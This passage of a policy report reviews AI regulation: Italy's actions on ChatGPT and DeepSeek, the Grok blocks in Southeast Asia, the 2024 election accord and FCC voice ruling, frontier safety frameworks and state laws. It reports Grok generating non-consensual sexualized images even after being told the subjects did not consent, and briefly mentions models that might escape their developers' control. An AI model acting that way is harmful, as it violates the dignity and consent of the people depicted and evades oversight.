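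The judge disagreed because the board's opinion describes the question as arising "mainly" with continuing violations, which does not exclude finished ones. Under the Garante's distinction, a court would also have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it could tell which authority should have heard the case.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga made this point when they criticized the ruling. The ruling did not cover the 2023 emergency order, which the Garante had issued before Ireland took the lead, but it removed the only penalty for breaking that order's condition on the campaign. Just after the judgment, before it had seen the court's reasons, the Garante could not yet say whether it would appeal.

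A company with an EU base can still face urgent action. Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority adopt provisional measures for up to three months when people's rights are at immediate risk. The lead authority can also go to court. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X, Musk's social network, from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended a month later.

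### Whether the Garante stretched its power

Criticism began within days. Scudiero (2023), in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, argued that the ban in effect granted the moratorium on generative AI that Musk and others had just demanded in an open letter. Scudiero also saw a paradox in requiring age checks, because checking ages properly means collecting more personal data. Yoti, the age-check service OpenAI later chose, partly supports this point. It estimates age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or scans an identity document, but it passes none of this data to OpenAI.

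The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected to the procedure in a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quotes. Stanzione had signed the order alone, on the grounds that the matter was too urgent to convene the board. The order did not explain the urgency, and ChatGPT had already been public for four months. The board's ratification on 8 April remedied the lone signature but did not supply the missing explanation.

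Privacy law also fit some complaints better than others. Telling people that a company holds their data is one of its core requirements. The complaint that ChatGPT gave children answers unsuited to their age is closer to content regulation, and the rule on accurate data was not written for programs that invent facts. In its 2024 decision, the Garante described the accuracy question as far from resolved.

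OpenAI argued that it was a small research organization that had not planned to run a major consumer service. The Garante replied that the law had applied all along. It said that data protection is a fundamental right under the EU's Charter, and that a company must respect it before it starts using people's data, however popular the product becomes. In a report to Parliament, published by the Camera dei deputati, the Garante conceded that law inevitably moves out of step with technology.

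On the whole, the conditions support the Garante. None limited what ChatGPT could do or stopped OpenAI from training new models, as a moratorium would have, and most were duties that the GDPR places on any company. The order was severe for a first step, but the Garante agreed to suspend it after 12 days.

### The same power against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante used Article 58(2)(f) against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. It sent the company questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU law did not apply to it. A day later, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. This time the limit was permanent, although the investigation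 was still open.

The Garante rejected the claim that DeepSeek was not operating in Italy. The app was no longer in app stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. The company stored their data in China, published its privacy policy only in English and had not appointed the EU representative that the law requires. In its order, the Garante warned of criminal penalties and fines but did not list changes that would let the service return.

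The ban was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum cites it as the most visible sign that data protection authorities can reshape how AI companies operate in Europe, but excluding DeepSeek is a different result from the one the Garante got with OpenAI. As far as the Garante's order shows, DeepSeek did not change how it handles data. A company that says it has no interest in a market has little reason to negotiate over access to it, and without an EU office it has little there for a regulator to seize. The order also covered only the companies' own service. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone in Italy can still run them on other machines.

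Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reports that the Garante also asked the government to block the app. If so, it requested the kind of measure that governments in Southeast Asia took against Grok a year later.

### The blocks on Grok

Grok is built into X, which xAI owns. A version of its image tool released in July 2025 had a "spicy" mode with fewer limits on adult content. From December 2025, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. This happened thousands of times an hour at the peak in early January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

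Fortune (2026) reported that Malaysia's communications regulator, MCMC, sent notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January. On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, and MCMC blocked it on 11 January, calling the companies' replies insufficient. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January. Its telecoms regulator cut off access within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026).

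| Country | Legal route | Blocked | Restored | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | A 2020 ministerial regulation that makes online services keep prohibited content off their systems | 10 January | 31 January, conditionally | X's written commitment to specific improvements |
| Malaysia | The regulator's powers over obscene and grossly offensive online content | 11 January | 23 January | X's confirmation that it had added the required safeguards |
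| Philippines | A request from the cybercrime agency to the telecoms regulator | 16 January | 21 January | xAI's pledge to disable image manipulation and exclude pornography |

The governments did not have to show that xAI intended any of this. Under the Indonesian regulation, for example, it was enough that the service made prohibited material available. All three governments said they would keep monitoring Grok, and Malaysia had hired lawyers to start legal proceedings. Even so, Malaysia restored access two days after a meeting with X, based on what Bernama, the state news agency, describes as "initial confirmation" of the safeguards.

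The blocks were also incomplete. *Grok blocked* (2026), published in the newsletter Nusantara Notes, reports that its writer could still use Grok inside X on 12 January because Indonesia had left the social network itself open. If other users could too, the block did not cover the place where most of the public abuse was happening.

The UK could use its Online Safety Act, but it moved more cautiously. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but it must persuade a court to have a service blocked under the Act. X changed its UK terms, and Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (2026) counted seven new references to "content harmful to children". Bloomberg found that Grok kept operating in the United States with little government intervention.

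### What changed on Grok, and whether it lasted

X announced its main changes on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. X would also stop people from generating images of anyone in underwear or similar clothing, but only in countries where such images were illegal.

It is unclear how much the blocks contributed to X's restrictions on Grok. The limit to paying subscribers came before any country had blocked Grok. Two countries had blocked it by 14 January, but X also faced Ofcom's investigation and pressure from the European Commission. The Philippine block came after the announcement. Only the Philippine pledge clearly went beyond what X had already announced, since it covered image manipulation of every kind. The Italian case offers much better evidence of cause and effect, because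 one regulator wrote the list of demands and OpenAI worked through it.

Two sets of journalists then tested whether the new limits worked. A reporter at The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so for free in its app, on X and on a website that required no account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

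In a wider test, nine Reuters journalists gave Grok a series of prompts after X announced its curbs. Grok still produced sexualized images when they warned that the people shown had not consented, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* adds that Grok edited photographs even after the reporters said the people in them were abuse victims.

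Reuters published its findings on 3 February, three days after Indonesia announced that it would restore access. The findings show that the company's general safeguards were weak. They provide less evidence about whether X kept its promises to Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, because X set some limits country by country. A government that restores access on a written assurance needs to run similar tests itself from inside the country, and any regulator could afford to repeat them every week.

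Regulators could easily find evidence in both cases. Newspapers had reported the ChatGPT bug before the Garante acted, and Grok posted its images publicly. Evidence that a new model helps people build weapons would be much harder to get, and privacy law would not apply unless the model also mishandled personal data. Blocking a website would not recall the model either, which is one reason the US government's use of export controls against an Anthropic model in June 2026 was such a departure.

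## The 2024 election accord and the US ruling on AI voice calls

More than 40 countries held elections in 2024, and companies and regulators had known about most of them for years. Two interim instruments appeared that February. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls (automated phone calls) already covered AI-generated voices. On 16 February, at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defense and foreign policy, twenty technology companies signed an accord against AI fakes in elections.

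The ruling came 271 days before the US presidential election of 5 November, and the accord came 263 days before it. Taiwan and Indonesia had already held their elections by the time of the accord, and thousands of people in New Hampshire had received a call in a fake version of President Biden's voice before either measure.

### What the companies promised in Munich

The AI Elections Accord, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing AI-generated sound, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials say or do, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It doesn't cover text, so a chatbot that told voters the wrong polling day would fall outside it. It also exempts research models and models meant mainly for business customers, and a political consultancy might well be one of those customers.

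The accord has seven goals and eight commitments, which the companies agreed to pursue "through 2024".

| Commitment | How far the wording goes |
|---|---|
| Technology to identify AI images or certify where content came from | "Supporting" its development, and "working toward" machine-readable labels "as appropriate" |
| Assessing models for election risks | To understand how people might abuse them, with no duty to publish the results |
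| Detecting fakes on the companies' own platforms | "Seeking to detect" them |
| Responding to fakes they find | "Seeking to appropriately address" them, perhaps with a label or context |
| Cooperation across the industry | Sharing best practices and "exploring pathways" to share tools |
| Openness with the public | "For instance", publishing policies |
| Work with academics and civil society | "Continuing to engage" with them |
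| Public awareness | "Supporting efforts" such as education campaigns |

With most of these verbs, a company promises only to try. No company promised to remove fakes, and a platform could leave one up as satire without breaking the fourth commitment.

The first twenty signatories, as listed by GCC Business News, included model developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, social networks such as Meta, TikTok and X, the security firm McAfee, the chip designer Arm, and ElevenLabs, whose software clones voices. The list covered many well-known companies, but not xAI or the image generator Midjourney. The Munich Security Conference later counted 27 signatories.

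The accord sets no date for progress reports and no measures of success, and it gives outsiders no right to check compliance. When it came out, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

### Asking the companies for evidence

A year later the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the signatories had reported. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had written to them in May 2024 asking for details. The accord's website had invited updates that September, and in December the Brennan Center had asked all 27 for anything they wanted to add.

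Warner got some information from 85 percent of companies, while fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website and twelve answered the Brennan Center. Six companies replied every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Warner probably got more replies because a committee chair can hold hearings and propose laws, while a research institute can only publish a critical report.

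The emails published by the Brennan Center (2025) show that some replies contained little information. The request, sent on 18 December, asked each company to describe its specific efforts on each numbered commitment by 16 January. ElevenLabs answered the same day by pointing to its October update on election preparations. Google referred to its entry on the accord's website. Amazon replied on 28 January with several paragraphs about its general approach to responsible AI, including watermarks on its images and videos, but did not mention elections.

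The reviewers rated each reply on each commitment as met, partly met, or not met. They gave no rating where a commitment could not apply, as with content policies at Arm. On average, companies addressed 66.4 percent of the eight commitments. The replies varied by subject:

- On detecting fakes, X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing any mechanism.
- On cooperation across the industry, Stability AI cited its membership of a content-labeling initiative but no concrete contribution to it.
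- On public awareness, Anthropic's reply to Warner covered the other seven commitments and omitted this one.
- Google got full marks on public awareness for its letter to Warner, which described information panels about elections and €25 million for media literacy.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that Google's website update earned only a "partly met" on that same subject because it described support for media literacy in general terms. Google's conduct was the same in both cases, but its description differed. The reviewers reduced this problem by taking each company's best rating from the three rounds, but the ratings still mostly reflect what companies disclosed, as the scores for the 2023 White House commitments did. The reviewers accepted every claim as true, and 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings went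 to companies that had sent no report.

The Brennan Center wants binding regulation, so it unsurprisingly concludes that voluntary pledges are no substitute. More practically, it proposes that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with experts from universities and civil society supervising the auditors. Such audits would have cost large companies very little, and they would have shown whether companies that reported nothing had also done nothing, which the review could not determine.

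### The fake Biden call

On the evening of Sunday, 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to potential voters in the state. A voice like Biden's told them to "save your vote" for November, implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey" because Biden is known for the word. A street magician generated the voice with ElevenLabs software for $150. Kramer then had the calls display the household phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

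The operation took a few days and needed no technical skill from Kramer. ElevenLabs signed the Munich accord 26 days after the call. The accord probably would not have stopped the call even if it had been in place, because its main technical remedy is labeling, and a person listening on the phone cannot see a label.

### Why the FCC could rule in 18 days

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has consented. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking. Such calls therefore need prior consent, unless an exemption applies, and must identify who is responsible for them. The commissioners adopted the ruling on 2 February, and it took effect when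 it was released on 8 February, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls.

The FCC had done most of the work on its ruling before the Biden robocall gave the commissioners a reason to finish, so the short gap between the call and the ruling makes the agency look faster than it was. It had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, 84 days before the ruling, and suggested then that voice cloning fell under the 1991 law. A federal appeals court had also described an artificial voice in 2023 as including one that AI originates. By 16 January 2024, five days before the Biden call, 26 state attorneys general had written in support. According to the ruling, no commenter opposed the conclusion.

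Even 84 days is quick, and the legal form explains why. Before an American agency can impose a new duty, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and adopt a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. An agency that explains what an existing duty means can skip those steps because the duty already legally exists. The FCC also took the slower route, publishing a proposed rule under the same title in September 2024 that would have made callers disclose their use of AI. It was still developing its AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency in November, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

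Interpreting an old law is faster than passing a new one, but the interpretation cannot go beyond the old law's words. The 1991 Act is about consent to phone calls, so the ruling did not cover fake videos on social media. It also did not prohibit calls that used a clone of a candidate's voice if the listener had agreed to receive such calls.

The ruling may not have been necessary for a call like Kramer's, because he sent a recording and the Act covers prerecorded voices whether or not AI made them. The FCC had already fined two other men more than $5 million under the same Act for voter-suppression calls in 2020. The ruling mattered more for AI systems that hold live conversations, because their makers might otherwise have argued that the systems were equivalent to human agents.

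### The Federal Election Commission's choice

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, faced a similar decision. It had asked for comments on banning deceptive AI in campaign advertisements, as FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks noted in a statement accompanying the ruling. In September 2024, more than a year after it first asked, the FEC declined to write a rule and instead issued an interpretation confirming that the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting other candidates applies regardless of the technology used.

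Both agencies therefore issued interpretations, but the FEC's came about seven weeks before the presidential election and rested on a much narrower law. Apart from fundraising fraud, the ban it interprets covers only candidates and people acting for them. It does not cover an anonymous prankster or a consultant who acts alone, as Kramer said he did. The robocall law applies to almost anyone who makes a call, and the FCC, state attorneys general and the people called can all enforce it. A full FEC rule could have given campaigns clearer examples of what to avoid, but only Congress could have extended the ban to other people.

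### Who paid for the calls

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, rather than under the robocall law it had just interpreted. The FCC treated the cloned voice only as further evidence of that intent, so the same law would have applied if Kramer had hired an impressionist. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million after the FCC had first sought $2 million. Dori (2024), a telecommunications lawyer, notes that the FCC did not accuse either Kramer or Lingo of breaking the robocall law. Lingo had failed to follow the rules for authenticating caller ID, which the FCC was enforcing for the first time. Lingo also agreed to check its customers more thoroughly, which may do more to prevent similar calls than the payment.

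New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 22 counts, including 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison. Kramer admitted creating the calls, but the jury acquitted him on every count (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

The robocall law was finally applied in a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. Kramer never responded, so the court treated the facts they alleged as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable under the robocall law, the Voting Rights Act and two state election laws. Each voter was due $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under the state laws, and the magistrate judge tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. None of the three had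 been fooled, and all had voted. On the robocall claim, the magistrate judge quoted the 1991 Act and did not mention the FCC's ruling.

On 21 November 2025, 22 months after the calls, the court ordered Kramer to pay the $22,500. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he refused to pay this or the FCC's fine because a jury had acquitted him. According to Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs, the court also permanently barred him from running similar schemes.

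In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FCC's power to issue fines without a jury, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The FCC won because its orders have little effect on their own. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that a company or person has to pay only after the government has sued and won before a jury. The government would therefore still have to prove its case in court to collect Kramer's $6 million fine. An earlier decision, *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), weakened rulings like the one on AI voices by allowing trial judges to interpret the robocall law without following the FCC's reading of it.

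### How much deceptive AI content appeared

Fewer fakes appeared than many people had feared. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *Wired* and found no intent to deceive in half of them. The Brennan Center acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of any major election.

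Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gives AI companies and public policy some of the credit for the quiet year. That may be right, but a quiet year is weak evidence for it. Nobody measured how many fakes the same companies' tools were producing before February 2024, so there is no baseline. Both counts above also include only fakes that somebody noticed, and convincing fakes are the most likely to go unnoticed.

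There are other explanations for the calm. People who want to mislead voters can crop a video or invent a quotation for free, and the accord acknowledges that such "cheapfakes" serve the same purposes as AI fakes. Much of what the companies reported was also under way before they signed. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, for example, Adobe cites its role as a co-founder of two content-labeling bodies that existed before 2024.

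Companies that make image and voice tools could have provided better evidence by publishing how many requests for deepfakes of candidates they refused each month, and researchers could have done so by sending the same requests to signatories' and non-signatories' tools. One of the accord's seven goals was to evaluate the outcomes together, but none of its eight commitments clearly covered this.

The FCC's ruling is also hard to credit with the calm, because Kramer's calls came before it and the penalties he faced relied on other laws. The best sign that the robocall law restrains anyone came two years later, when a political group asked for permission to make such calls.

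### What was left by the 2026 midterms

The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024, 319 days after the companies signed it and two weeks after the Brennan Center sent its questions. The signatories do not appear to have agreed on a successor for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The threat continued, and Just Security reported that researchers had found a Russian-linked network of websites with AI-generated disinformation before Germany's election in February 2025.

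The FCC's ruling lasted longer. It survived the change of president in 2025, and calls using AI voices still required consent in October 2026. But Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported on 7 October that the FCC was considering an exception for political groups. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked for a waiver that would let political groups call cellphones without consent, using artificial or prerecorded voices. It argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the current rules restrict free speech. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that allowing such calls so close to the midterms would create "a huge opportunity for abuse".

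The FCC had sought public comment on the request and could have ruled as soon as late October, days before the election. A waiver would have removed the consent requirement for the political callers whose conduct had prompted the FCC to finish its 2024 ruling, though AI voices would still have been "artificial" in law. Laws against deception and voter intimidation would also still have applied to the calls.

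## The Seoul commitments and companies' own safety frameworks

The election accord asked companies only to make an effort, which left outsiders little to hold them to. Three months later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an online meeting that the UK and South Korea hosted. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and which safeguards the company would then apply.

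According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would define the thresholds at which it would judge a risk intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish the details before the next summit, in France. If safeguards could not keep the risk under the threshold, the company agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The White House commitments of 2023 contained no promise to stop. But because each company would choose its own thresholds, one that set them high enough might never have to stop anything.

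### Who published a framework

The Seoul signatories came from more countries than the White House signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere, France's Mistral AI, two organizations from the Gulf, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Meta and xAI also signed, although xAI had not joined the White House commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations joined later. By 7 February 2025 there were twenty, including the chip designer Nvidia and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, though DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

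The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, 265 days after Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had little left to do because they had published frameworks before they signed, Google only four days before. The coding company Magic and Naver followed in the summer of 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. Nvidia had a framework by spring 2025.

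xAI posted a draft in time, but the draft covered only future models that the company was not yet developing. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date in May, and published one in August 2025.

The other eight signatories had published no framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese companies. None of them faced any consequences. The failure hardly matters for Inflection and Samsung, which were not building models near the frontier. It matters more for Zhipu and MiniMax, whose models compete with Western ones and have weights that anyone can download.

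Twelve of the twenty companies published frameworks, which is a better result than the election accord achieved and easier to attribute to the Seoul commitments. Nine of the twelve had no framework before Seoul, and five of those nine finished within days of the deadline. The deadline probably helped because the companies had promised a public document, so anyone could see whether it existed.

### From a test result to a decision to pause

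Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how these frameworks are supposed to work, because Anthropic has had to apply it. In the version in force in May 2025, a model crossed one capability threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

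Anthropic had to test a new model against its thresholds whenever the model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. It defined that partly by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A fourfold rise in effective compute triggered new tests, as did six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model.

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic ran these tests on Claude Opus 4. In one small trial, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and on 22 May 2025 it applied the required safeguards as a precaution.

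One set of safeguards covered use of the model. Filters checked conversations as they happened and blocked help with biological weapons. The other protected the model weights from theft, for example by requiring two people to approve access.

If Anthropic had been unable to meet these standards, the policy would have required interim measures that gave the same protection. If those had failed too, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model and train nothing comparable until its security was adequate. It never reached that step. The trigger for a pause was therefore inadequate safeguards, so a company that builds its filters in time can pass every threshold without stopping.

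Anthropic made each of these judgments itself, including how to read the trial. In mid-May 2025, about a week before the safeguards took effect, it also changed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who set out to steal the weights. The company described this as a clarification of which attackers the standard covered. Critics objected that it had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. The change may have been reasonable, because stopping a determined insider is very hard, but the timing made it impossible to tell whether Anthropic would have delayed Claude Opus 4 under the old wording.

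### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI, grades all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

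Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may be natural in a young field, while other industries have had decades of practice. Their more serious criticism is that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its promise.

SaferAI's scores are lower than those in the study of the White House commitments, where Anthropic got 80 percent, because the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had taken the actions they promised. SaferAI compared the promises with a standard of good risk management that it had helped to write and that no company had agreed to meet. An airline's safety manual would presumably score well on that standard, but airlines have accident statistics to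 work from, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The ranking is more informative about the companies than the low scores are, and a high score would not show that a company follows its own framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, rated eight developers in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. The ratings covered their safety frameworks, published risk assessments and governance, among other subjects. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest grade.

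### How companies revised their promises

Every company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, and the leading ones have done so repeatedly.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones; stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard | Looser |
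| September 2025 | Google | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation; extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaced its firm promise to pause with a conditional one; promised regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |

Under its 2025 clause, OpenAI would make an adjustment only after confirming that the risk landscape had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and checking that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy already had a similar exception, a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them. Google described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if all the relevant organizations adopted them.

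The companies argue that their own restraint achieves little once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without protection. For misuse this is sound up to a point, because someone who wants help with a weapon will go to the unprotected model, so filters on the other one stop few attacks. The argument is much weaker for other dangers. If a model might escape its developer's control, each badly secured model adds its own risk, whatever a competitor has done. The clauses also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, which critics call a race to the bottom.

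In February 2026, Anthropic made the largest change to its framework. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved much of the old promise into the second group. Anthropic now said it would delay development if it both led the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors pressed ahead.

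Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, welcomed the new disclosures but warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. That criticism is hard to answer, because a threshold is useful when the company commits to it before it has a finished model and customers waiting. Still, a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and Anthropic at least changed its promise openly.

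### California and New York make publication a duty

Until 2026 a company could have deleted its framework without breaking any law. California changed that with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul commitments, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

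SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must write a framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to cover:

- the thresholds that the company uses to identify catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them
- its safeguards, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
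- how it protects unreleased model weights
- its use of outside assessors, and how it responds to incidents

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

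SB 53 is the clearest case so far of a voluntary promise feeding into a statute. Its subjects closely follow what companies had already written in their own frameworks, and several could comply mostly by keeping a web page up to date. That made the law easier to pass, but it also means SB 53 does not set the thresholds. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains why, which is why Anthropic's February 2026 revision was lawful.

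The duty to follow the text matters more, because it lets an outsider file a legal complaint when a company breaks its promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company itself rated as high-risk for cyberattacks, without the safeguards against a misbehaving model that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Stelling and colleagues had warned of this problem. Because companies write their own frameworks, a law that requires them to follow those frameworks is only as strict as the wording they choose.

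New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires companies to publish frameworks, and it covers much the same companies. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. That office could be the most useful addition, since California relies on an attorney general with many other laws to enforce. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's amendments removed that ban, so neither state's law prohibits such a release.

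### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

If companies loosen their promises because of their rivals, the obvious remedy is for the companies to make promises jointly. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably the same day.

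Six days later, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in northern California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

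The suit's obvious weakness is that four executives can praise the same idea in public without having agreed to anything. The plaintiffs must show an agreement because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior alone is not enough to bring such a case to trial.

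A real agreement between companies would be more vulnerable under antitrust law, and good intentions might not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against members bidding against each other on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A pact to train models more slowly because racing is dangerous seems to rest on a similar argument. An agreement on common safety tests would be easier to defend, because it would leave the companies free to compete on everything else.

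Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration saw as a way for the leading companies to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley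 and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests ways to structure safety talks without an exemption.

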